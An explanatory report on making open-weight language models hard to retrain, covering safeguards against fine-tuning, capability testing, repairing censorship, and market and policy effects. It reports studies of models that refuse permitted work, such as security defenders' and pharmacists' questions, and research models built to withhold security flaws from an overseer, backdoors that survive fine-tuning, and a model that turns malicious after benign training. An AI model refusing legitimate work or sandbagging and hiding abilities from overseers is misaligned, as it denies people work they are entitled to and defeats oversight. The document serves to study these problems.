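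Few researchers have run such tools on models hardened against retraining. One of the rare exceptions is representation noising, whose developers probed their own model. O'Brien and colleagues also write that little research has examined how deep and shallow ignorance differ inside a model. Most of the expected effects on interpretability are therefore inferred from how each method works.

The practical loss also depends on how useful the tools are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether activation-reading tools help predict how a change in the prompt would alter a model's answer. On Gemma, an open model from Google, predictions made with the tools were no better than those made from the transcript alone.

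### Planting flaws in models

Researchers can test a detection method on a model with a deliberately planted flaw, because they know what the method should find. But the flaw has to be hard to remove, or almost any method will succeed.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built a model that checks code for security flaws. It reports the flaws that a weaker AI overseer would also spot and withholds the harder ones. Before they applied TAR, 64 steps of training on unrelated chat made the model report 23% of the hard flaws. The original model found 32% after the same training, so the model had regained most of the withheld ability that this test could recover. The researchers then used TAR to protect the withholding behavior instead of a refusal, and the share of hard flaws reported after the chat training fell from 23%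 to 3%.

Tamper resistance can therefore help safety researchers as well as obstruct them. A detection method that succeeds on Finke and colleagues' model has passed a harder test than earlier models could provide. The habit did eventually weaken under chat training. The model reported at most 14% of the hard flaws through 384 steps but 40% after 512, and with still more training its output became incoherent.

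Researchers can plant a flaw only in a model that can still be trained. Finke and colleagues started from an ordinary Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. SpecDef would have stopped their work, and a model hardened with TAR against hacking might have lost general ability as it trained on vulnerable code. For now, researchers can pick a different model. If every strong open-weight model were hardened, they would have to plant flaws in older or weaker ones, and their results might not carry over to the models people use.

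### Retraining as a safety test

Testers can fine-tune a model to see whether suppressed knowledge comes back. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of test to safety engineering, where designers make buildings strong enough to hold several times the expected load.

They tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made with eight unlearning methods meant to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, against eleven attacks. Five attacks used only prompts, and six changed the model's weights or activations. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and for models treated with three of the methods described earlier. Guessing would score 25%.

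| | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score out of ten, before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Tampering can recover most of the hazardous knowledge in a model after circuit breaking, although a tester who could only send prompts would conclude that nearly all of it was gone. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 models tested, and at least as much as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute in 60. Fine-tuning is therefore useful for testing hosted models too, since it gives a cautious estimate of what some undiscovered prompt might bring out.

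OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for a similar purpose before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers tried to maximise the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity to learn how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make it. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are a poor guide to what happens once someone removes the refusals. On one biology test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained version beat OpenAI's baseline for human experts.

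In OpenAI's tests, the retrained model generally scored below o3, a hosted model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found in further tests that the retrained model performed about as well as o3. The retrained model scored slightly higher than other open-weight models on some biology tests, but retraining barely improved its cybersecurity scores.

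Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They did not retrain the rival open models for comparison, so they probably underestimated what those models could do, which somewhat strengthens their conclusion.

### When the test finds nothing

If testers fine-tune an ordinary model thoroughly and find no dangerous ability, they have fairly good evidence that it isn't there. The same result on a hardened model means less. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that the ability is present, and let *s* be the chance that the test finds it if so. Assuming the test never finds an ability that isn't there, the probability that the ability is present after a negative result is

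p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden ability. If a test finds hidden abilities 95% of the time, a negative result lowers that chance to about 5%. If hardening cuts the test's success rate to 30%, a negative result lowers it only to about 41%. These rates are invented, but experiments show that hardening can make tests miss hidden abilities.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues began with a Llama model that scored 20% on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning. Ordinary retraining raised its score above 60% within about 120 steps at every setting they tried. When they applied SpecDef to the same unlearned model, retraining broke it and its score stayed near 20%. SpecDef removes no knowledge, so a tester who relied on the second result would miss an ability that retraining easily recovered without SpecDef.

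The outcome can also depend on a single training setting. In the same study, a TAR model was at 31% after 510 steps at the most cautious setting, but passed 60% in about 126 steps at the next setting up. An outside group that could afford only one run might report either result.

A model can be slow to retrain even if it learned the material during pretraining. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues took O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, whose pretraining data included the hazardous biology, and changed its weights without changing the function it computes. The altered model then took 225 steps to reach 60% on the questions used for training, compared with 150 for the filtered model as released, whose pretraining data excluded that material. On questions outside the training set, the two finished at 43% and 45%.

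Testers might sometimes get around the problem by reading a model's written reasoning, as Finke and colleagues' planted-flaw model shows. After TAR, chat training made the model report only 3% of the hard security flaws. But before the chat training, it had identified hard flaws in its written reasoning about as often as the original model did. Someone with the weights could read that reasoning and see that the model had the ability. Finke and colleagues expect future models to be able to do such reasoning without writing it down. Testers would then need to find it in the activations.

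Editing a model's activations may partly substitute for retraining it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a method based on such edits recovers hidden ability as well as fine-tuning does on multiple-choice reasoning, though its success on code is more limited. SpecDef shouldn't interfere with this kind of test, but latent adversarial training might.

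### Can the developer test first?

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by testing the model before hardening it. Because the hardening can't yet interfere with retraining, the tests should give a cautious estimate of what an attacker could achieve by the same methods after release. The gpt-oss study shows that a company can run such tests and publish the results.

But outsiders would have to trust the developer's result. They could not repeat the test on the hardened weights, and the developer would have good reason to keep the retrained version private, as OpenAI did. Most developers have not published even a result like this, and gpt-oss was the only exception among frontier models that Casper and colleagues knew of. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not mention tampering.

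An honest developer can also miss things. Wallace and colleagues planned for an attacker with more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but they acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, so a real attacker might do better. If someone invented a better testing method a year after release, outsiders could try it only on the hardened copy, and the developer might have little incentive to rerun its tests.

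Wallace and colleagues expect that releasing stronger models safely will probably require new measures, such as hardening the models against certain kinds of fine-tuning. Such hardening would make studies like theirs harder for others to check. A developer could reduce the problem by lending the unhardened weights to a few outside testers.

### Models with and without the knowledge

Pretraining data filtering can help researchers because it produces models that really lack knowledge of a particular subject. Peleg and colleagues write that the ideal check on their measurements would be a model trained from scratch without the subject, but they considered this too expensive and used questions about invented authors instead. The comparison is imperfect because these questions differ from questions about Harry Potter in many ways besides whether the subject was in the model's training data.

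O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models allow a cleaner comparison for hazardous biology, because a researcher can ask both the same question and compare their activations. The release also includes models with circuit breaking, alone and combined with filtering, so researchers can also compare missing knowledge with knowledge that is present but scrambled.

Casper and colleagues suggest studying models that are ignorant of a hazardous subject to design better training objectives, which could eventually improve hardening. Current methods often scramble a model's activations without much evidence that an ignorant model's activations would look scrambled. A developer might, for example, train a model so that its activations on hazardous text resemble those of a model trained on filtered data. The 64 unlearned models that Che and colleagues released would also help, because they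 include eight stages of training for each of eight methods and so show how suppression develops.

Outside researchers have already used the paired models to challenge a published result. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues needed both models for their experiments on filtering.

The usefulness of pairs like these depends on how well the filter works. *Under the Influence* (2026) compared models trained with and without chosen data to check whether influence functions identify the right documents. Filtering out text that supported particular facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only three or four percentage points, so the filtered models were not very different from the others. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed too much, including ordinary biology. To make up the missing tokens, they trained their filtered models on some of the remaining text more than once. A difference between their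 filtered and unfiltered models could therefore come from the removal of the targeted text, the loss of ordinary biology, or the repetition.

It would also be hard to publish both filtered and unfiltered versions of a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues could safely release their unfiltered model because it was weaker than open-weight models already available. The unfiltered version of a frontier model would be the model the developer was trying not to release. Public pairs will therefore probably be limited to small models, and researchers won't know how well findings from them apply to the largest models unless a developer lets some of them study a larger pair in private.

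## Can users still correct a hard-to-retrain model's faults?

Users can still correct most faults in today's hardened models, mainly because the hardening is weak. A safeguard against one hazardous subject should not interfere with fixing unrelated faults. Hardened refusals are more of a problem because models commonly refuse too much, and correcting that means training the model to refuse less, which is also what an attacker does.

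Being able to repair a model matters more when its weights are open, because nobody can withdraw a bad release. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt (the instructions given to a model before every conversation) that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Someone running an open-weight model can also change its system prompt, but they have to hear about the fault and fix their own copy.

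OpenAI's tests before the release had generally looked good, although a few testers felt the model was slightly off. Hardening a model also happens before release, when the developer does not yet know which faults users will find.

### Political censorship

The best-known repair of an open-weight model is Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that declined to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. According to a 2025 eWeek report, Perplexity, an AI search company, said it couldn't use R1's reasoning without first dealing with the bias and censorship. The company published the retrained model as *R1 1776*. Its model card describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and reports that the retrained model matched the original at mathematics and reasoning.

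The repair was easier to undo than Perplexity's test suggested. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) audited a 70-billion-parameter version of the repaired model. At full precision it answered political questions, but after quantization to 8 bits it refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version would discuss. Perplexity had been serving the quantized version to its customers, and had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. That would explain why safeguards are so easy to remove, and a user's repair may be just as superficial.

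Refusals are only part of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that outright refusals are relatively rare in DeepSeek's answers, and that the model more often omits material that appeared in its own reasoning or adopts official language. Training away the refusals may therefore leave most of the slant in place. The amount of censorship also varies between models. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1, and found that V3 censored its answers to about 13% of them.

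Hardening against biological weapons probably wouldn't have stopped Perplexity from retraining R1, since political history has little in common with virology and TAR models could still learn economics. SpecDef, which makes retraining fail on any text, would have blocked that retraining, but other methods might still have worked. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that reduced R1's political refusals by editing or removing particular weights, without further training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found an internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both R1 and Qwen3, and used 30 neutrally worded questions to measure its effect on the answers. If such a feature has a strong effect, a user could suppress it while the model runs, without changing the weights.

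It also helped Perplexity that R1 had already been trained on the history. Rager and colleagues could get R1 to produce detailed accounts of events it would not normally cover. If DeepSeek had filtered those events out of the pretraining data, Perplexity would have had to teach R1 about them from scratch. That would take little work for a few well-documented events, and a user could also paste an account into the prompt. If a government removed a whole century of history, there would be much more to restore.

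### Bias, needless refusals, old facts, personal data and backdoors

The table gives the expected effect of each kind of hardening, based on how it works. It has no column for locks such as SpecDef because they block every repair that needs retraining.

| Fault | Hardening against one hazardous subject | Hardened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Political censorship | Little effect | Blocks the repair if the developer protected those refusals too |
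| Bias, such as ranking women's job applications lower | Little effect, unless the blocked task is one that auditors need | Little effect |
| Needless refusals in medicine | May interfere near infectious disease or toxicology | Direct conflict |
| Needless refusals in computer security | Serious interference if the subject is hacking | Direct conflict |
| Outdated facts | Little effect outside the subject | Little effect |
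| Personal data that someone must remove | Little effect outside the subject | Little effect |
| Planted backdoors | Little effect, unless the backdoor concerns the subject | May make a backdoor that produces refusals harder to remove |

Needless refusals are rare in medicine. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four proprietary models in nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate, at 0.44%, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. But refusals can affect the people with the best reason to ask. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 mental-health conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests about patient care written as if by clinicians. All of these models are hosted, so customers have to wait for the company to fix them.

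The problem is much worse in computer security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts on average, counting vague answers as refusals. Llama-3.3-70B, the open-weight model, refused 6.6%. Refusal rates were highest for securing a system against attack (43.8%) and analysing malicious software (34.3%). The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised (21.8% compared with 11.6%). Since explaining didn't help, a defender with an open-weight model would have good reason to retrain it, but that would mean training on the kind of text that a safeguard against hacking is meant to resist.

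Correcting a single fact or removing one person's data is difficult even in an ordinary model. Casper and colleagues note that factual edits often fail to carry over to related questions and can have unwanted effects elsewhere. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) tested combinations of fact editing, unlearning and compression, and found that they interfere with one another. Compression made editing and unlearning less effective, unlearning was especially hard in a compressed model, and the order in which the methods were applied made a large difference. A clinic that has to delete a patient's details from a quantized model should probably go back to the full-precision copy, remove the data there and compress it again.

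A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning does not always remove it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a planted backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after researchers retrained the model to sort news articles, and it could not be detected from the model's sorting accuracy. A user who knows about a backdoor can train against it directly, if the model can still be retrained.

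### Can hardening fix a mistake in place?

TAR trains a model to keep a behaviour the developer chooses, even under a simulated attack. Its objective doesn't depend on whether that behaviour is good. If the developer replaced harmful requests with questions about Taiwan, the same procedure would train the model to keep refusing those. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged this problem when they proposed self-destructing models. The model's creator decides which uses to block, and they warned that such judgements "can themselves encode biases".

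Researchers have already used these techniques to protect unwanted behaviour. In the planted-flaw experiment described earlier, TAR made a model keep withholding the security flaws it had found. *Watch your steps* (2025) used a related kind of meta-learning to build a model that behaves normally until a user fine-tunes it on harmless data, then becomes malicious. The argument therefore holds in principle, but whether it matters in practice depends on how long the protection lasts.

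Current safeguards don't resist retraining for long, so they wouldn't reliably stop users from removing censorship built into a model. In one comparison by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, eight safeguards against hazardous biology, including TAR, representation noising and circuit breaking, failed after 20 to 66 training steps at the setting least favourable to the defender. A November 2026 review, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, concludes that current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a user can make, including fine-tuning, pruning, merging and steering.

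General locks are a more plausible way to entrench a fault, because the developer doesn't have to predict what users will want to change. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is applied during pretraining. Only 70% of the model's weights are trained, and the developer keeps the list of them secret. The rest stay at their random starting values, and the trained weights adapt to them. Fine-tuning the whole model later disturbs both sets and hurts performance. Someone with the list can change only the trained weights and avoid part of the damage.

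Even with this lock, users could still teach a model a good deal, though substantially less than they could teach an ordinary one. Full fine-tuning raised an ordinary 1.1-billion-parameter model from 38% to 69% and the locked one from 42% to 60%, averaged over nine results from a standard set of language tests. Nobody knows whether the lock's effect would be larger or smaller in a model hundreds of times the size. *Beyond the Binary* suggests a stricter version, with encrypted parameters that only authorised users could modify. Whoever issued the keys would then decide which faults anyone could fix, and a developer bound by censorship rules would be unlikely to give Perplexity a key.

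Hardening against misuse fails once someone publishes a copy without safeguards, and hardening that preserves censorship likewise fails once someone publishes a corrected copy. Perplexity's page for R1 1776 has shown 57,030 downloads in one month, and few of the people who downloaded it could have retrained a model with 671 billion parameters. Hardening too weak to stop determined attackers would probably also fail to stop a company like Perplexity from correcting a model.

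Making a model hard to retrain hinders the correction of small, local faults more than the removal of safeguards. Thousands of people want a model that never refuses, so somebody will make one. Hardly anyone outside a particular hospital wants its model to stop confusing two local referral forms, so the hospital can't count on someone else to fix it. The hospital also has less room for error than an attacker, because it can't use a model that retraining has made worse at medicine. I think this is the most realistic way, for now, that hardening could entrench faults. Specialists could still repair well-known faults in a modestly hardened model, but obscure faults would be permanent for the people they affect.

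### Protection from accidental damage

Hardening can also help honest users, because ordinary fine-tuning sometimes accidentally weakens a model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. Screening the data for toxic content doesn't prevent this, because the examples contain none.

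Results vary a lot between datasets. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from and found no significant safety benefit overall. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its parent, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Training on medical questions rewards a model for answering, which may make it less likely to refuse.

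Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a more exact explanation in *Safety Offset Learning*. They trained models to answer harmless requests they had initially refused, then measured how often the models still refused harmful ones. In two runs with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model had initially refused 91% and 94% of the harmless training requests. After training, it failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests in one run but only 5% in the other. In the run with little damage, the model could fit the new examples by learning a narrow exception, whereas in the other it couldn't and became less likely to refuse any request. They ran each condition only once, but the gap is too large for chance alone to explain. Training on ordinary harmless datasets, which contain few requests that models initially refuse, did comparatively little damage in their tests.

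The clearest evidence that hardening helps comes from TamperBench, where average harmfulness after benign fine-tuning was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without. Hossain and colleagues picked the training settings that did the most harm, so a typical user would probably see less damage to either model. Booster also had some success, though uneven, against lightly contaminated data, which is encouraging for a company that fine-tunes on chat logs containing a few abusive exchanges.

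CRL's failure to stop attackers may help people who want to repair a model. Training on something else affects refusals only weakly, as a side effect, while a deliberate repair targets them directly. A moderately strong safeguard could therefore prevent accidental damage and still allow repairs. CRL appears to be roughly that strong, though Hossain and colleagues didn't test repairs. A safeguard strong enough to stop attackers would also resist repairs.

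Honest users can also put the safeguard outside the model. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a clinical system for places with poor internet access that checks each question in ordinary software before the model sees it. The software rejects requests for drug doses and prescriptions, and it made no mistakes on a small sample of 21 test questions. Retraining or replacing the model doesn't affect this filter. An attacker would delete it, but a clinic has no reason to. For users who know they need protection, such a filter is more dependable than hardened weights. Hardening is still better for people who fine-tune a model without realising that its refusals might change.

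### A hospital pharmacy

Suppose a hospital pharmacy runs an 8-billion-parameter model on its own computers so that patient records stay in the building. Pharmacists ask it for the highest safe dose of morphine for a patient with kidney failure, or how much paracetamol would endanger a child. The model often refuses because the questions resemble ones about poisoning or self-harm. The pharmacy has 2,000 old questions with staff-approved answers.

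With an ordinary refusal safeguard, fine-tuning on those answers would probably fix the problem in an afternoon. But it could also make the model more willing to help with fraud or violence, as in the more damaging run by Wang, Hu and colleagues. Mixing in ordinary harmless examples may not be enough to prevent this, since doing so only partly reduced the effect in their experiments. The pharmacy should test the model on a few hundred unrelated harmful requests before and after training. If the model complied with none of 300, its true compliance rate for requests of that kind would probably be below 1%.

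The result of retraining a model with a hardened refusal safeguard depends on how strong the safeguard is. A CRL model would probably learn to answer the dosage questions and might keep more of its other refusals, which would make it the better choice. A more resistant safeguard might react to the pharmacy's examples as it would to an attack, since a pharmacist's question about a fatal dose reads just like a poisoner's. The pharmacy could end up with a model that still refuses the dosage questions or has become worse at everything else.

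A data-filtered model avoids most of this. If the developer removed only material about biological weapons, the model should still know about painkillers, and the pharmacy could retrain it normally. The model might know less about antibiotics if the filter was crude. The developer could also add ordinary refusals, and the pharmacy could loosen them without giving the model the filtered knowledge. Loosening them might still make the model more willing to help with fraud, so the pharmacy would need the same test.

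| Safeguard | Can the pharmacy fix the dosage refusals? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | Very probably | Other refusals weaken too |
| Refusals with moderate hardening | Probably | The repair takes more attempts |
| Refusals with strong hardening | Perhaps not | The model still refuses, or loses general ability |
| Filtered data with ordinary refusals | Very probably | Gaps in neighbouring medical knowledge, and other refusals weaken too |

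In all four cases, the pharmacy might do better not to rely on the model's memory for doses. *Aletheia*'s software blocks dosage questions because a small fine-tuned model will usually give a number, and a wrong one could kill a newborn. The pharmacy could have its software look up the drug in the hospital's formulary (its approved list of medicines and doses) and put the entry in the prompt. Filtered models can use documents supplied this way. A model that refuses the question would probably refuse it even with the entry attached, so the pharmacy would still need to be able to correct the refusals.

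## Who gains and who loses in the market for open models?

A hospital pharmacy whose model still refuses dosage questions after retraining can accept the refusals, pay the developer for a corrected version, or switch to a model that is easier to retrain. The developer would earn money from its safeguard if the pharmacy paid, but would lose a user if it switched. For now most users can switch, because there are plenty of models that haven't been made hard to retrain. A developer that is alone in making its models hard to retrain therefore probably loses more than it gains, and many of its former users would move to Chinese models.

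### What small firms get from open weights

Three providers supply roughly 88% of the hosted AI that US enterprises build into their products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, an AI company with a stake in open models. A firm that builds on one of these services depends on the provider's prices, rules and continued existence.

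Users can suddenly lose access to a hosted model. In June 2026 a US government ban took Anthropic's hosted model, Fable 5, offline for a time. The Chinese company Zhipu released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and, according to The Next Web, cited the ban as evidence that American models can't be relied on. Six weeks later, investigators studying a break-in at Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions, after American closed tools had refused to analyse the attacker's code. According to Lawfare, a company that runs such a model on its own hardware can also guarantee that its sensitive data stays there.

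None of these advantages requires retraining, so a firm could also get them from a hardened model, unless the model refused requests the firm needed it to answer.

| | Hosted model | Hardened open-weight model | Adaptable open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | Yes | Not from people who have a copy | Not from people who have a copy |
| Can the firm keep its data on its own machines? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
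| Can the firm train it for its own work? | Only through the supplier, if the supplier offers this | Depends on selectivity | Yes |
| Can other companies sell adapted versions? | No | Depends on selectivity and the licence | Yes, if the licence allows it |

Hardening threatens the items in the last two rows of the table. Suppose a small company sells record-keeping software to vets and has 50,000 consultation notes that it is allowed to use for training. If it can retrain a model on them, it can build a product that a larger rival without the notes would struggle to copy. Otherwise, it can only write better prompts or look up notes as needed, which everyone else can do too.

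Even when a company can adapt a model's weights, it still depends somewhat on that model. An adapter works with one particular set of weights and is usually useless with another model, so the company must train again if it switches. Its lasting assets are the collection of notes and the ability to train some model on them at a reasonable price.

### The developer's own copy

A developer that hardens a model at the end of training still has the weights from just before. It can fine-tune those cheaply and sell the result, while everyone else has to work with the hardened version. The most it can charge for a job is roughly

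highest price = min(C_hard, C_rival + S)

where C_hard is what the customer would spend retraining the hardened model, C_rival is the cost of the same job on a rival's model, and S is the cost of switching.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the veterinary company's job costs $2,000 on an ordinary model and $20,000 on the hardened one, and that switching to an ordinary model would cost another $5,000. The hardened model's developer can then charge just under $7,000 for work that costs it $2,000. If no rival had a suitable model, it could charge nearly $20,000. Competition from unhardened models therefore limits what the developer can charge, even for customers who never switch.

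The developer's advantage also depends on how the model is hardened. A method that hinders all retraining, such as SpecDef, would give the developer an advantage in every line of business. TAR would give an advantage mainly in fields close to the restricted subject. Filtering the pretraining data gives little or none, because a developer that trained only a filtered model has no better copy to sell. Encrypting the parameters would give the developer the most control, since it could charge for the key.

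A paid fine-tuning service also has a safety purpose, because the developer can screen customers and their training data. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer hardened its open model for safety or for commercial reasons. They could get some evidence by checking what else the hardening blocks. If a developer says it is protecting against biological weapons, but the model is also hard to fine-tune on veterinary notes, either the method is crude or the developer has another reason for using it.

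Developers of free models already look for ways to earn money from them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, finds that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company can read a licence before it builds anything, but it might discover that a model is hard to retrain only after several failed training runs.

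Independent fine-tuning services would lose more than most. Thinking Machines' Tinker, for example, could not offer fine-tuning for a model that only the original developer can adapt.

### Could hardening lead to more open models?

The comparison so far has been with an adaptable version of the same model, which some developers would never release. If a developer would otherwise keep the model on its own servers, a hardened release gives people access to the weights, even if they can't retrain the model.

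Some evidence, including OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release, suggests that safety affects these decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thinks tests should determine whether the risks of open models can be reduced, and calls recent research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" promising.

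Let *q* be the share of hardened releases that would otherwise have stayed closed, *g* the average gain to users from each of those, and *l* the average loss to users from each model that would otherwise have been adaptable. Users as a whole come out ahead if

q · g > (1 − q) · l

If the gain is four times the loss, hardening helps users as long as more than a fifth of hardened models would otherwise have been closed. But the gain and the loss differ between groups. A journalist who wants to run a strong model privately may gain a lot when a model is released hardened instead of kept closed, and lose nothing when an adaptable model becomes hardened. The veterinary company could gain nothing in the first case and lose a lot in the second.

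The argument has two weaknesses at present. Current hardening is too weak to change a cautious developer's mind, and developers also have commercial reasons to keep their models closed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still depend on selling access to closed models. A free download of their best model would compete with that business, however safe the model was. A general lock on retraining might reduce this worry, because rivals couldn't adapt the model into competing products. The developer might then release more, but largely for commercial reasons rather than safety.

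### Can a hardened model be open source?

The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI includes the freedom to modify a system "for any purpose, including to change its output", and requires that people have the preferred form for making modifications. The Initiative's older definition for software has a similar requirement, which rules out deliberately obfuscated source code. Such code runs normally, and the licence may permit changes, but nobody would choose to work on it.

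SpecDef similarly makes weights harder to change without affecting how the model runs. The definition doesn't mention hardening, but a reasonable test of the preferred form is which version the developer itself would start from to change the model. A developer using SpecDef or TAR would start from the weights it had before hardening, so the released weights are not the preferred form. A developer that filtered its pretraining data would start from the released weights, so a filtered model could meet the definition.

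A defender of hardening could reply that the definition guarantees permission and materials but doesn't promise that retraining will be easy. A model with a trillion parameters can still be open, even though hardly anyone can afford to retrain it. That is true, but the model's capability depends on its size, and the developer has to deal with that size too. Hardening adds a difficulty for other people that the developer can avoid.

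Releasing everything the definition asks for would also undo much of the protection. The training code would include the hardening step, so anyone rebuilding the model could leave it out. Few attackers could afford to rebuild a large model, but the definition gives checkpoints, copies saved earlier in training, as an example of what a developer might publish. If a developer published a checkpoint from before the hardening, attackers could download an unhardened model instead of rebuilding one.

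The label may not matter much in practice, since even ordinary open-weight releases rarely meet the definition. Users need a developer to say plainly that it has hardened a model, and against what.

### If only some developers harden

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. When House committee chairmen began investigating DoorDash, they acknowledged that companies' reasons for using these models include lower cost and "greater customization" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). If American developers made their models harder to customize, the Chinese models' advantage in customization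 would grow.

Suppose 1,000 companies use an American developer's open model, 300 of them retrain it, and 15 of those 300 work close to a restricted subject such as virology. About 15 companies have a reason to leave if the developer makes the model hard to retrain only on restricted subjects, but all 300 do if it makes all retraining hard. People who want to misuse the model can leave too, and may switch to the same Chinese model as the companies. The developer would then have lost up to 300 users, along with the tools and corrections they might have published, and prevented very little misuse.

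Companies that switch from an American model to a Chinese one must rebuild their software around it, and may have to retrain it to remove political censorship that the American model didn't have. The House committees warn that Chinese models can also differ in behaviour and security in ways ordinary tests may miss. Checking for these differences may take a large company several weeks, and a two-person start-up may skip it.

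#### What happens if the Chinese supply shrinks

This reasoning assumes that unhardened alternatives remain available, but Beijing may restrict them. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, even by barring public release. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect three levels of control, in which basic models would be free to release, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would be restricted to China.

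In October China proposed new export controls. The Straits Times commentary *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) says Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now. It warns that a cut-off could devastate start-ups and research institutions outside China that have come to depend on these models. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft controls as a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open weights.

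Even under strict controls, a company could keep retraining its existing copy of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter Chinese model from July 2026, but that copy would gradually fall behind newer models.

If Chinese developers stopped releasing new open models, hardening by American developers would prevent more misuse but also burden honest users more, because both attackers and users would have fewer alternatives. A government therefore can't assume that honest users will be able to switch to other models while attackers won't.

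#### Sharing the cost

Developers would have less to lose by making their models hard to retrain if their rivals did the same, or if someone paid them to do it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) suggests a way to pay them. Hedlin wants the US government to promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, paid only once their open models meet set standards for performance and safety. He also wants American researchers to develop safeguards that users can't easily remove, and to share them with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

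Such a payment could also protect users if the standards included a test of whether models can still be fine-tuned for benign tasks. A developer would not qualify if its model resisted attack but couldn't learn to sort insurance claims. Hedlin does not propose such a test, but without one the government might pay for crude protections that pass the safety test but also block benign fine-tuning.

Getting Chinese developers to join would be harder, but not impossible. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech put openness alongside security and control, and that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance them. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could lead it to favour control. He also notes that Chinese models already have some political discipline built into their weights. A government that wanted to preserve this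 might favour hardening for reasons that foreign users would dislike.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened to sanction the companies that make them. Officials were especially concerned about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and accused the maker of Kimi K3 of distilling an Anthropic model.

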